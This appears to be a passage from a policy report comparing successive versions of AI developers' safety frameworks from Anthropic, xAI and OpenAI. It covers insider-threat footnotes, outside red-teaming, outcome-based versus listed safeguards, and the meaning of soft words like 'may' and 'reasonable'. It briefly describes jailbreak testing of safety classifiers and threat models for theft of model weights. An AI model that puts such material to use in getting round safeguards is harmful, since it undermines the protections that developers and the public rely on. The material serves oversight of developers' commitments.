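The change also looked suspicious because it took effect in May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections for the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had prepared the protections because it expected upcoming models to be increasingly likely to need them. Greenblatt worried that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one. He also listed innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or might have decided only after the policy changed that the model needed ASL-3.

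Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it was about to apply for the first time, which makes the revision more urgent to review. The dates alone don't show whether the company ever broke the old rule.

### A dispute over who counts as an insider

Anthropic staff discussed the footnote publicly in November 2025, in replies to Habryka's *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* (2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their data centers, and Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of them could arrange to have the weights stolen. Anthropic had promised to resist "corporate espionage teams", so Habryka thought this vulnerability would put it in breach of its policy.

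Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in its partners' data centers too, and later pointed to the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the May change put this kind of attack out of scope, and cited a US government definition of "insider threat" to support a broad reading.

Habryka asked between five and fifteen people and reported that they found the broad reading of "insiders" unnatural, taking the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed this, saying he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

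That reply exposed another ambiguity. Karnofsky had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, but the footnote refers to access to *systems* that process the weights, which could include a technician who maintains the servers. He said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way. He later added that he thought the standard covered attackers on partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights, and he promised to argue for a clearer policy next time.

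The screener can establish that the footnote lowered the requirement, but not by how much, because neither version says how many people the footnote excluded or defines them clearly enough to work it out. Whether the change was "minor" depends largely on that number. Anthropic may well be right that the footnote made little difference to the risk.

### xAI's promise of outside testing

In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, published in February 2025, xAI wrote that "we will subject Grok to adversarially testing its safeguards", using "both internal and qualified external red teams". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The word "will" makes the testing a firm commitment, and the clause specifies the testers, but it sets no deadline or frequency and requires no proof, so a single round of testing would have satisfied it.

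xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which followed in August, omits the February draft's promise of outside testing. A keyword search could easily miss this, because "external red teams" still appears in the sentence that lets xAI share unredacted publications. That sentence comes from a nearly identical one in a different section of the February draft, so pairing it with the promise would wrongly suggest that xAI had softened a duty to test into an option to share documents.

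Other passages in the August version come close:

- xAI says that it continually evaluates and improves its models' resistance to adversarial attacks. This may have absorbed the promise of testing, but xAI could do all of it in-house.
- It mentions independent assessments of its models' hacking skills. Those measured what the models could do, not whether the safeguards would hold, and xAI did not promise more of them.
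- It works with "private testing firms", among others, to identify the steps in a weapons project that its safeguards should block. That is advice on designing safeguards, not a test of them.

None of these requires an outsider to attack the safeguards. A developer that tested the safeguards only with its own staff would break the February promise but comply with the August version, so the August version isn't at least as strict.

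xAI had labeled the February text a draft, though, and expected it to apply only to future models that were not yet in development. One could argue that xAI never made a binding commitment and so had none to withdraw. That might matter in court, but it's a weak reason for a screener to ignore the change. The draft was a public statement of what xAI intended to do, and its authors knew how to write "may" or "potentially" when they wanted to: in the very next sentence, they said that they would "potentially" explore rewards for people who find flaws.

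The August version was stricter in other ways. It applied to current models, and it replaced the draft's "X%" placeholder with a requirement that a deployed system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Neither version is therefore stricter in every respect. The screener should still report the loss of outside testing, since a limit on harmful answers in xAI's own test doesn't replace an independent team looking for ways around the safeguards.

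xAI did not restore the promise in December 2025. xAI listed "red-teaming and internal testing" among the ways it might discover an incident, without saying who would do the red-teaming. In the June 2026 version, xAI refers to red-teaming in its passages on evaluating models, controlling AI agents and judging whether a model has reached a threshold, but none of those passages requires the testers to come from outside.

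There is some evidence that the gap affected practice. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August version, says that xAI treated its safeguards as essential to safety in its model card but reported no red-teaming of them.

### Where matching breaks down

Field-by-field matching works only if the fields are in the text, and sometimes the developer keeps them in an unpublished document. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said it keeps a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to apply stronger safeguards. It treats the list as sensitive but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. The secrecy is sensible, since the list might help someone build a weapon. But if Anthropic removed an ability from the list, ASL-3 could apply later than before without any change to the public text.

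xAI has done something similar with attackers. In December 2025, it said that its security was sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". In June 2026, it said instead that it would maintain a documented "Security Goal" identifying the attackers its measures are designed to stop, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. That is a longer list of attackers, but the clause doesn't say how well xAI must protect against any of them. The screener should enter "unknown" for that part of the requirement, not "unchanged", and the reviewer should ask to see the document.

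Undefined terms are a different problem, because the developer may not have decided what they mean. Anthropic said in version 2.2 that where its policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgment of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and try to clarify the wording in the next update. Until then, what the policy required could change even though its wording did not. The practical solution is to compare the versions under each reasonable reading and flag the revision if any reading gives a reduction. For the insider footnote, the new version is weaker whether "insider" means only Anthropic's employees or includes its partners' staff, though this doesn't settle how much weaker.

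Comparing versions of a framework cannot reveal the loss of a safeguard that the developer never wrote down. In August 2025, xAI described its information security only in general terms. In December, it added that its practices included encrypting model weights, limiting access by role and monitoring for unauthorized transfers. It may have introduced these measures that autumn or had them for years. Now that xAI has named them, a screener can notice if one is missing from a later version. A developer that documents its safeguards fully can therefore be caught weakening them in more ways than one that says very little.

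## When a list of specific safeguards becomes an outcome to be achieved

Clause-by-clause matching fails when a developer replaces a whole list of measures with a promised result. Nothing in the new text corresponds to "we will log every access", and the developer might continue logging or stop. The screener then has to compare a list of tasks with a required level of protection. Legal scholars have studied the choice between these two kinds of clause for decades, usually to advise governments on which to write, and their work helps explain when the replacement is safe.

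### What each kind of clause costs

Lawyers call a clause a rule if it names the required measure and a standard if it names only the aim. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by whether their content is set before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers choose the number before anyone drives, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterward what was reasonable.

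A rule costs more to write, since someone has to research the right answer in advance, while a standard costs more each time someone has to work out what it means. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r to apply once, and a standard costs S to write and s to apply once. Over n uses, the rule is cheaper if

R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S) / (s − r).

If a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour to apply each time, and a standard takes 10 hours to write and 10 hours to apply each time, the rule takes less total time from the eleventh use onward. This seems to favor standards for AI, because few models cross a new threshold in any year and the best safeguards for one may be out of date for the next.

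The argument for stating an outcome instead of listing safeguards depends on somebody independent deciding later what the outcome requires. A company that writes its own framework, applies it and judges the result is very close to a driver deciding whether their own speed was reasonable. The company also knows far more than outsiders about what each safeguard would cost, so it can say that the cheap option was all anyone could reasonably expect.

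Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A screener needs the same distinction, because a long clause can still leave the important decisions until later. The ASL-3 security section in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy is longer than the appendix list it replaced, but it leaves more for Anthropic to decide.

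### Why an outcome needs a measurement

Regulators call an outcome-based requirement a performance standard. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) examines the prospects and limits of such standards in health, safety and environmental protection. They are attractive because they let a firm use a cheaper or better method that the regulator hadn't thought of. A list of specific safeguards can also do harm if it makes a firm spend its security budget on outdated controls.

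The weakness of requiring an outcome is that someone has to measure it, and the measurement may not show whether it was achieved. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because their software recognized the test and turned the pollution controls up. In the 1990s New Zealand moved to a building code that set outcomes such as keeping water out, and tens of thousands of homes built afterward leaked and rotted. When a home was approved, nobody could observe whether its walls would stay dry for decades.

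In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese argued that regulators should still use performance standards in some cases, but should look closely at how anyone would enforce them. A shorter essay, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), recommends the same scrutiny of the alternatives. That seems right, since a firm can complete every item on a list and still be easy to steal from.

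Theft of model weights is especially hard to measure. A year without a known theft could mean that security was excellent, that no capable attacker tried, or that one succeeded unnoticed. The developer therefore needs a substitute measure, such as a simulated attack, and the value of the promise depends largely on how good that substitute is.

Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, also describe rules that require firms to plan how to reach a public goal, without fixing the measures or the result. A food company, for example, has to identify where contamination could enter its process and decide how to control it. This approach suits industries where firms differ a lot and results are hard to measure, which is largely true of AI development, but it still needs an inspector who can reject a bad plan.

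### The security list that Anthropic replaced

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy is the clearest case of replacing a list of specific safeguards with an outcome to be achieved. In the changelog, Anthropic described its new ASL-3 safeguard requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and states can't without "significant expense" | Anthropic is "highly protected" against most attackers |
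| Access to weights | Central, restricted storage; indirect access through managed interfaces; controls that need several people | Strong access controls, which Anthropic expects to include minimizing and monitoring access |
| Software | Strict inventory; cryptographic signatures enforced at deployment | Secure software supply chain, which Anthropic expects to include an inventory and checks on programs |
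| Use of the model | Limits on inferences for each set of credentials; blocking of malicious queries | No specific equivalent |
| Training secrets | Access to training techniques and model settings only for those who need it | No specific equivalent |
| Testing | Dedicated security red team with ongoing access to design and code | Plans for audits, which Anthropic expects to include independent expert testing |
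| Analysis of threats | No specific equivalent | Formal map of attackers, assets and routes of attack |

The old list was less firm than a table makes it look. Anthropic called its items "security themes" and used "should" for some and "must" for others. It said they were only a preview of a fuller list it would publish after a forthcoming RAND report. RAND published that report in May 2024, but the fuller list never appeared, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

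Even so, version 2.0 makes a narrower promise than version 1.0, although the changelog says Anthropic had "clarified" which attackers the standard covers. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to make theft expensive for states. Version 2.0 puts state programs that specifically target Anthropic out of scope. A security system that stops criminals but that a determined state could defeat at little expense would fail the old test and could pass the new one.

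The requirement to compartmentalize training secrets also disappeared from the ASL-3 standard. It reappeared among the non-binding planned controls that Anthropic published online. Anyone who judged the change only by how well it protected the weights would have missed this loss, because training secrets are a different asset.

Other changes added requirements. Version 2.0 requires Anthropic to map its threats and plan an audit of the whole program, whereas Anthropic could have put every control listed in version 1.0 in place without doing either. Neither version therefore requires everything the other does.

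### The deployment measures

The deployment measures in version 1.0 were more concrete than the security list, and more of their detail disappeared.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | World-class experts must fail to get information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse"; at least "many dozens of hours" expected per topic | Realistic attackers must be "highly unlikely" to get, consistently, information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophe |
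| Subjects tested | At least extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity | The capability that triggered the standard |
| Fixing weaknesses | Promptly, for example in half the time in which catastrophe could realistically occur | Promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability |
| Records | Inputs and outputs kept for at least 30 days | "Any necessary retention of logs" |
| Internal use | Automated detection, 30-day logs and monitoring for abnormal activity | Alternative controls for trusted users that give "equivalent levels of assurance" |
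| Other AI labs | Sharing of information about vulnerabilities and incidents | No specific equivalent |
| Ongoing evidence | No specific equivalent | Evidence, specified in advance, that would show the risk is within the accepted range |

Version 1.0's rule on records required Anthropic to keep logs for at least 30 days, so keeping them for only seven would have broken it. Under version 2.0, seven days might be enough if Anthropic decided it needed no more, though it might also decide that it needed a year. The new wording could therefore lead to better protection than the old, but it no longer guarantees 30 days of logs.

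The red-teaming clauses are harder to rank. "Greatly increases" sounds like a higher bar for harm than "significantly enables", and an attacker who succeeded once might not count as succeeding "consistently". But the old clause also covered how often the model gave harmful answers, so the difference may be small. Anthropic said in a footnote that it had deliberately left the number of hours, the testers' level of access and the pass mark out of the new criterion.

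The requirement to specify evidence in advance is a real addition, because a developer that decides beforehand what would count as failure will find it harder to explain away a bad result. The versions of the deployment requirements are therefore also incomparable, though a reviewer can name what was lost.

### SaferAI's objection and the replies to it

SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues later wrote their study of twelve frameworks, lowered its grade for Anthropic's policy from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the rewrite. In its objection, which appears in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argued that Anthropic had stopped detailing its measures and now promised to show, when the time came, that it had met its objectives. He thought Anthropic was asking the public to trust it, and that the change would make it easier to put growth ahead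 of safety as competition intensified. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology matured.

SaferAI slightly overstated the contrast between the old and new versions. One of its examples was the phrase "mandatory external reviews", which came from the ASL-2 list and which version 2.0 kept word for word in an appendix. A better complaint concerns ASL-3. Version 1.0 made the ASL-3 requirements cumulative, so the mandatory reviews applied at that level too. The ASL-3 sections of version 2.0 don't repeat that rule, and Anthropic says there only that it expects its audit plans to include independent testing.

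Anthropic said in the changelog that it made the change because outcome-focused requirements would let it adapt its safeguards as its understanding of risks improved. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it added that rapid progress made it hard to anticipate which measures would be appropriate, and that it had learned from its first year with the policy to build more flexibility into its policies.

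That first year is weak evidence for loosening the safeguards. All four shortfalls Anthropic reported concerned how it tested models for dangerous capabilities. The ASL-3 safeguards had not yet applied to any model, so Anthropic had no experience of the list being an obstacle.

Later experience gives Anthropic's position better support. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, one of the controls it emphasized was a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model weights. Neither the version 1.0 list nor the seventeen planned controls included it. The old list wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from adding this limit, because a list sets a minimum and does harm only if complying with it displaces better measures.

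A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* made a version of this argument, saying that nobody knew which measures would turn out best and that promising specific ones would waste resources. The author, who had at first considered the new security standard "just too vague for me to feel good about", agreed, and added that strong promises of this broader kind require outside auditing. Another reader pointed out that the new text was more exact about which attackers to stop and how to validate the defences, which matters more than a list of tools.

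A critic in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called version 2.0 "almost maximally flexible" and said it left decisions to the judgment of two executives. After a reply, the critic withdrew the claim that version 1.0 had fixed its evaluations in advance and part of the complaint about the chief executive's role, but still thought version 2.0 replaced fairly objective triggers with an opaque internal process.

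The person who replied found a different weakness in version 2.0. If Anthropic can't meet the ASL-3 standard, it can use interim measures that give the same assurance, with no limit on how long they can last. This lets Anthropic avoid one outcome-based standard by meeting another, and the same two executives approve the interim measures.

### OpenAI's cap on the remaining risk

OpenAI's revision looks similar, but its first framework already set an outcome. In the beta version of December 2023, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, both before and after safeguards. It could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or below.

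The grades had written descriptions. In the biological and chemical area, medium roughly meant that a model gave experts meaningful help in making a known threat, and high meant that it could help someone with basic training do so. Safeguards therefore had to bring a dangerous model down to a level OpenAI had described in advance. The scale was rough and the cap wasn't especially strict, but a reader could tell what the cap ruled out.

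Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, has no such cap. It requires safeguards for models with High capability to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision set "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

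Both descriptions could be accurate, because OpenAI might demand more evidence than before without fixing the standard that evidence must meet. The text therefore doesn't settle whether version 2 is stricter or looser on biological and chemical misuse. It would be stricter than the old medium cap if OpenAI decided that any meaningful help to weapons experts was too much, and looser if OpenAI accepted a larger remaining risk because a model was useful.

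The result for persuasion is much clearer. Persuasion was one of the four tracked areas in the beta, so OpenAI could not deploy a model that still scored high on it after safeguards. In version 2, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked areas, which also removed this cap on deployment. A screener should report this change separately, because an argument about the meaning of "sufficiently" could easily obscure it.

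OpenAI has since published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's law and the EU's AI Act. It covers OpenAI's publicly deployed models and, for the risk that a model circumvents human oversight, some used only internally. A full comparison with the beta would need to include this document, because a promise missing from one framework may appear in the other.

### Can the outcome stand in for the list?

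Five questions help decide whether a reader can compare an outcome with the list it replaced:

- Which attackers does it cover?
- What does it protect, or what harm does it prevent?
- How confident must the developer be?
- What evidence must the developer produce?
- Who judges that evidence?

| Question | Anthropic 2.0, security | Anthropic 2.0, deployment | OpenAI version 2, misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
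| Attackers | Seven groups included and two excluded | Those with "realistic access levels and resources" | Not specified in the standard |
| Asset or harm | Model weights | Catastrophic misuse of the capability in question | Severe harm, with a numerical definition |
| Confidence | "Highly protected" | "Highly unlikely" | "Sufficiently minimize" |
| Evidence | Threat map, controls, audit plans, Safeguards Report | Threat map, red-teaming, monitoring, Safeguards Report | Safeguards report; amount of assurance left open |
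| Judge | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

Anthropic's security standard does best because it names both the attackers and the asset. A reviewer could ask security experts how well the old list would have protected the asset against those seven groups, and get a rough idea of whether "highly protected" requires more. The experts might disagree, but they would be considering the same attackers.

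None of the three standards specifies the level of confidence required. "Highly unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, and these would require very different safeguards.

Outcome-based commitments also depend on the company to judge its own evidence. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but said it would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a Safeguards Report and sent it to the right people without checking whether the safeguards worked. An Anthropic employee argued in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that no outside body was then able to do a real audit. Someone from METR replied that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's limited capacity.

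If an outcome fails several of these questions, the screener should record the required protection as unknown and list the specific measures that are no longer guaranteed. The text doesn't support calling the new version "weaker", but a reviewer still needs to see the change.

### How the payment-card industry allows substitutes

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, has offered a "customized approach" since version 4.0 in 2022. A firm can follow a requirement as written, or it can design its own control and show that the control meets the requirement's stated objective.

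Passwords are a good example. The written requirement sets a minimum length of 12 characters, with both letters and numbers. The objective is that an attacker can't confirm a guessed password by brute force, meaning by trying huge numbers of possibilities. A firm that wants to do something else has to:

1. document its control and how it meets the objective
2. analyze the risk, showing that the control protects at least as well as the written requirement
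3. test the control and keep monitoring it
4. give the evidence to a qualified assessor, who designs and carries out separate tests.

An assessor who helped design the control is not allowed to assess it. Some requirements, including the ban on keeping card security codes after a payment has gone through, allow no substitutes.

Anthropic could have treated its 30-day logs this way by keeping the 30-day rule, stating its objective (perhaps that investigators must be able to reconstruct a serious attempt at misuse once they learn of it), and allowing another arrangement if an independent assessor confirmed that it worked equally well. The new wording would still be weaker under the set comparison, but minimum compliant protection would stay about the same if the assessor did the job properly. A reviewer could therefore reasonably approve the change.

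AI companies lack most of what makes this system work. Card companies can require businesses to comply before they take card payments, an outside council writes the objectives, and there is an established profession of assessors. An AI developer writes its own objective and can rewrite it. Assessors can also test a password control against well-understood attacks, but whether a chatbot will help with a weapon may depend on tricks that nobody has invented yet.

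### Alternative measures in the EU's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice uses a similar idea for AI. A developer that signs the Code must set a "Security Goal". xAI probably took the term from there for its own list of attackers. An appendix pairs security objectives with measures for achieving them, in areas such as stored copies of the weights, access through software interfaces, and insiders. A developer may depart from a listed measure, for example because its computer systems work differently, but must use an alternative that achieves the same objective.

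An outcome accompanied by a list of specific safeguards gives a reviewer a much better starting point than an outcome alone, because the listed safeguards remain in the text as a benchmark. If a developer drops one, the reviewer can ask which objective it served and what now serves that objective.

Unlike the card standard, the Code doesn't require an independent assessor to design a test for each substitute safeguard and confirm that it is as good as the original. The developer makes the first judgment, and the EU's AI Office may question it. Since the public may see only a summary of the framework, outsiders might not know that a safeguard had been replaced.

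The arrangement also covers only security. For deployment safeguards, the Code calls for "appropriate" measures that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking, and gives examples like filtering and staged access. It doesn't pair each example with an objective that a substitute has to meet, so a developer that replaced its output filter would have no specific benchmark to match.

### RAND's levels as a common scale

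If both versions of a framework referred to the same outside scale, a screener could compare them directly. RAND's five security levels are the best candidate for theft of model weights. Each level describes a system that can probably stop a particular class of attack:

| Security level | Attack it should probably stop | RAND's rough picture of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
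| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 skilled people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion |

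A developer that replaced a list of controls meeting level 3 with a promise of "level 4 security" would have promised more, even if the new text mentioned none of the old controls. Google DeepMind has referred to RAND's levels when recommending security for its capability thresholds. In version 2.0, Anthropic cited RAND's report only as guidance to follow "where appropriate", so readers must guess which level its standard matches. Anthropic's list of attackers suggests a standard near level 3.

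Anthropic's footnote on insiders shows how a commitment can fall between two of RAND's security levels. RAND's level 3 includes insiders as well as criminal groups. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy roughly matched this, because it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, so its standard was weaker than level 3 but stronger than level 2. Stating only a level number would hide that gap unless the developer also stated its exceptions.

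No official body certifies a level, and implementing RAND's benchmark measures doesn't guarantee one, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same company's level. The security needed for a given level may also rise over time. RAND describes attackers by their numbers, time and money, and AI tools can let a small team do work that used to need a larger one. Security that could stop a $10,000 attack in 2024 may not stop one in 2026, so a developer could keep the same controls and fall to a lower level.

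### Deployment safeguards have no settled scale

Nothing like RAND's levels exists for harmful use of a model that people can access. The obvious measure is how often attacks get through, but a lot of risk can remain even when none do in testing. If 300 independent attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent, since safeguards with that failure rate would block all 300 attempts about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, someone who made 500 attempts would have a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which makes the test result even less reassuring.

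Another possible unit is hours of expert effort, which version 1.0 used in its call for "many dozens of hours" per topic. Anthropic's later tests show that a count of hours is limited evidence that safeguards work. In a test of an early version of its classifiers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a reworked version online in February 2025, someone found one within about a week. Dozens of hours would have been a very low standard, so on this point Anthropic was right that a fixed list could become outdated.

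The time it takes to find a jailbreak is also a poor measure of how hard it is to use, because once somebody publishes one, others can copy it in a minute. A useful scale would have to account for how quickly the developer notices and fixes a break, who has access to the model, and how much harm a single answer can do. Until developers agree on such a scale, a reviewer can compare two deployment outcomes only by asking for the tests behind them, with the attackers, the effort and the pass mark written down before testing starts.

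## When firm duties become "reasonable measures", "appropriate" or "may"

A developer can loosen a requirement as much by changing one word as by rewriting a paragraph to replace a list of measures with an outcome. Soft words can remove a duty or leave its extent open to interpretation, and a screener needs to tell these effects apart. "We may test our filters" creates no duty to test, while "We will test our filters at reasonable intervals" does create one, though readers can disagree about how often.

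### Could the developer do nothing?

A clause with "may" imposes no duty if the developer could always skip the step, for no particular reason, and still comply. The test for "reasonable" or "appropriate" is whether anyone could honestly defend the weakest possible response. If some responses clearly fail, the clause still imposes a duty, and the remaining question is how many responses are open to dispute.

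| Invented clause | Could the developer comply without ever testing? | Who decides how much testing is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will test our filters every month." | No | The text settles it |
| "We will test our filters at reasonable intervals." | No | Anyone with the power to judge, such as a court |
| "We will test our filters at intervals we consider appropriate." | Probably not | The developer, if it is honest |
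| "We will test our filters, as appropriate." | Possibly | Unclear |
| "We may test our filters." | Yes | Nobody needs to |

The effect of "appropriate" depends on where it appears. In June 2026, xAI wrote that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations", so having no mitigations would break the framework. It also listed safety training, system prompts and filters, and said that it deploys them "as appropriate", a phrase missing from the December 2025 version. This could mean that xAI adapts each safeguard to the model, or that it can leave out any safeguard it thinks a model doesn't need. On the second reading, a model without filters for weapons questions might comply. The December list wasn't fully firm either, because xAI reserved the right to change its approach to make improvements. A screener should still flag the change, because on one reasonable reading it reduces the required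 safeguards.

"As deemed appropriate" is softer still. Stelling and colleagues quote the phrase from the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, where it applies to getting outside advice on the company's safeguards. To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that G42 thought the advice was appropriate and failed to get it, which is much harder than showing that the advice was needed.

Searching for the word "may" is a poor substitute for these tests because the word can appear in a firm duty, such as "We may release the model only after an outside audit". It can also simply describe what could happen. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI wrote that its risk assessment process "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", so an assessment could happen at any stage, but OpenAI doesn't commit to one at any particular stage.

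A "may" in an exception can weaken firm duties elsewhere. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI attached conditions, such as announcing the adjustment publicly, but a screener who compared only the clauses on safeguards would miss that OpenAI could now relax them.

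### What "reasonable" means in law

Negligence law requires people to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The standard is objective, so someone who tried their best can still be liable.

The best-known attempt to make it precise comes from an American case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

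B < PL.

For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a security control costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft that would cause $50 billion in losses by 1 in 10,000. PL is then $5 million, so a reasonable company would pay for the control. If the control lowers the chance by only 1 in 100,000, PL is $500,000, and the company could reasonably go without it.

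Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so two careful experts could easily disagree about whether "reasonable measures" include this control. But the loss in the formula includes harm to other people as well as to the company, so a developer that spent only enough to protect its own profits would fall short if a theft could do far more damage to the public.

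Juries seldom do this arithmetic. They often hear evidence of industry custom, but it isn't decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available device.

### The order against LabMD

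An employee of LabMD, a medical testing company, installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal information of about 9,300 people. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the FTC's order because it held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security had been unlawful, and objected only to the remedy. A company that disobeys an FTC order can face heavy penalties, so a court has to be able to tell whether the company obeyed. The judges imagined a hearing at which the FTC's expert said a reasonable program needed a particular control and LabMD's expert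 said it didn't. Nothing in the order would show which expert was right, so a judge who sided with the FTC would in effect be adding a new requirement to the order.

Courts routinely apply "reasonable" in negligence cases, where a jury looks back at one accident and one precaution that somebody left out. The order, by contrast, had to tell LabMD in advance how to build a whole program. A screener's position is closer to the judge's in the imagined hearing, because both must say what the words require before anything has gone wrong.

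The FTC responded by writing more specific orders. In *New and Improved FTC Data Security Orders* (2020), Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described three changes in seven orders from 2019. The orders still required a comprehensive security program, but added safeguards such as encryption, access controls, software patching and yearly staff training to address each company's failings. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions. Senior managers had to certify every year that the company had complied.

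A developer could combine general and specific wording in the same way. If it keeps its list of named safeguards and adds "and any other reasonable measures", the new text is at least as strict as the old. If it deletes the list and keeps only "reasonable measures", the text no longer requires any particular safeguard. Both versions contain the same soft phrase, so a screener should check what the developer deleted when adding it.

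### The same word without a judge

The same wording can bind a company less in a voluntary framework than in a statute. When a company and an injured person disagree about what counts as reasonable care, a jury can overrule the company. But the company usually applies its own reading of a voluntary framework, even if critics disagree, and members of the public generally can't sue to enforce it. The FTC can act against deceptive promises, but it would struggle to prove deception if a company had said only that it "may" do something and then didn't do it.

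California's SB 53 gives some promises a judge, because the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. The law is too new for anyone to know how courts will read these documents, and Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The likely effect depends on the wording:

- For "we will log every access", the state would need to show only that the developer didn't keep the logs.
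- For "reasonable measures", it would probably need experts to show that the developer's measures fell short. The *LabMD* decision wouldn't directly protect the developer, since it concerned a federal agency's order, but the developer could make a similar argument about fair warning.
- For "measures we consider appropriate", the state might have to show that the developer didn't believe its own judgment.
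- For "may", the developer has promised nothing for the state to enforce.

SB 53 may therefore turn "reasonable" into a real legal standard for some companies while leaving "may" as empty as before.

The law separately forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could matter where a company describes what it does instead of promising to do it. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said that it "intend[ed] to implement" appropriate information security. By August, it said that it "has implemented" such security. The second statement is firmer because it could be false when published, although it doesn't commit xAI to keeping that security in place.

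### How readers take vague words

Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues studied vague wording in privacy policies in *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (2016). They collected vague terms from 15 policies and sorted them into four groups:

- conditions, such as "as needed" and "appropriate"
- generalizations, such as "usually"
- modal words, such as "may"
- loose quantities, such as "some".

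The researchers then showed people pairs of statements containing different terms and had them compare the two. Comparing a pair is easier than rating vagueness on a scale, because people use scales differently. To turn the answers into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each statement a score *s* such that the chance of readers choosing statement *i* over statement *j* is

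sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

If two statements had scores of 3 and 1, for example, readers would choose the first 75 percent of the time. The ranking covers both single terms and combinations of them. In a further experiment using short scenarios, people were less willing to share personal information when the wording was vaguer.

The study shows that ordinary readers notice soft words and treat them as a warning. But a vague clause can be stricter than a precise one. "We will keep the logs for an appropriate time" is vague but requires keeping some logs, while "we may delete the logs after exactly 30 days" gives an exact number but requires nothing. A screener that scored clauses by vagueness could easily rank the second as stricter.

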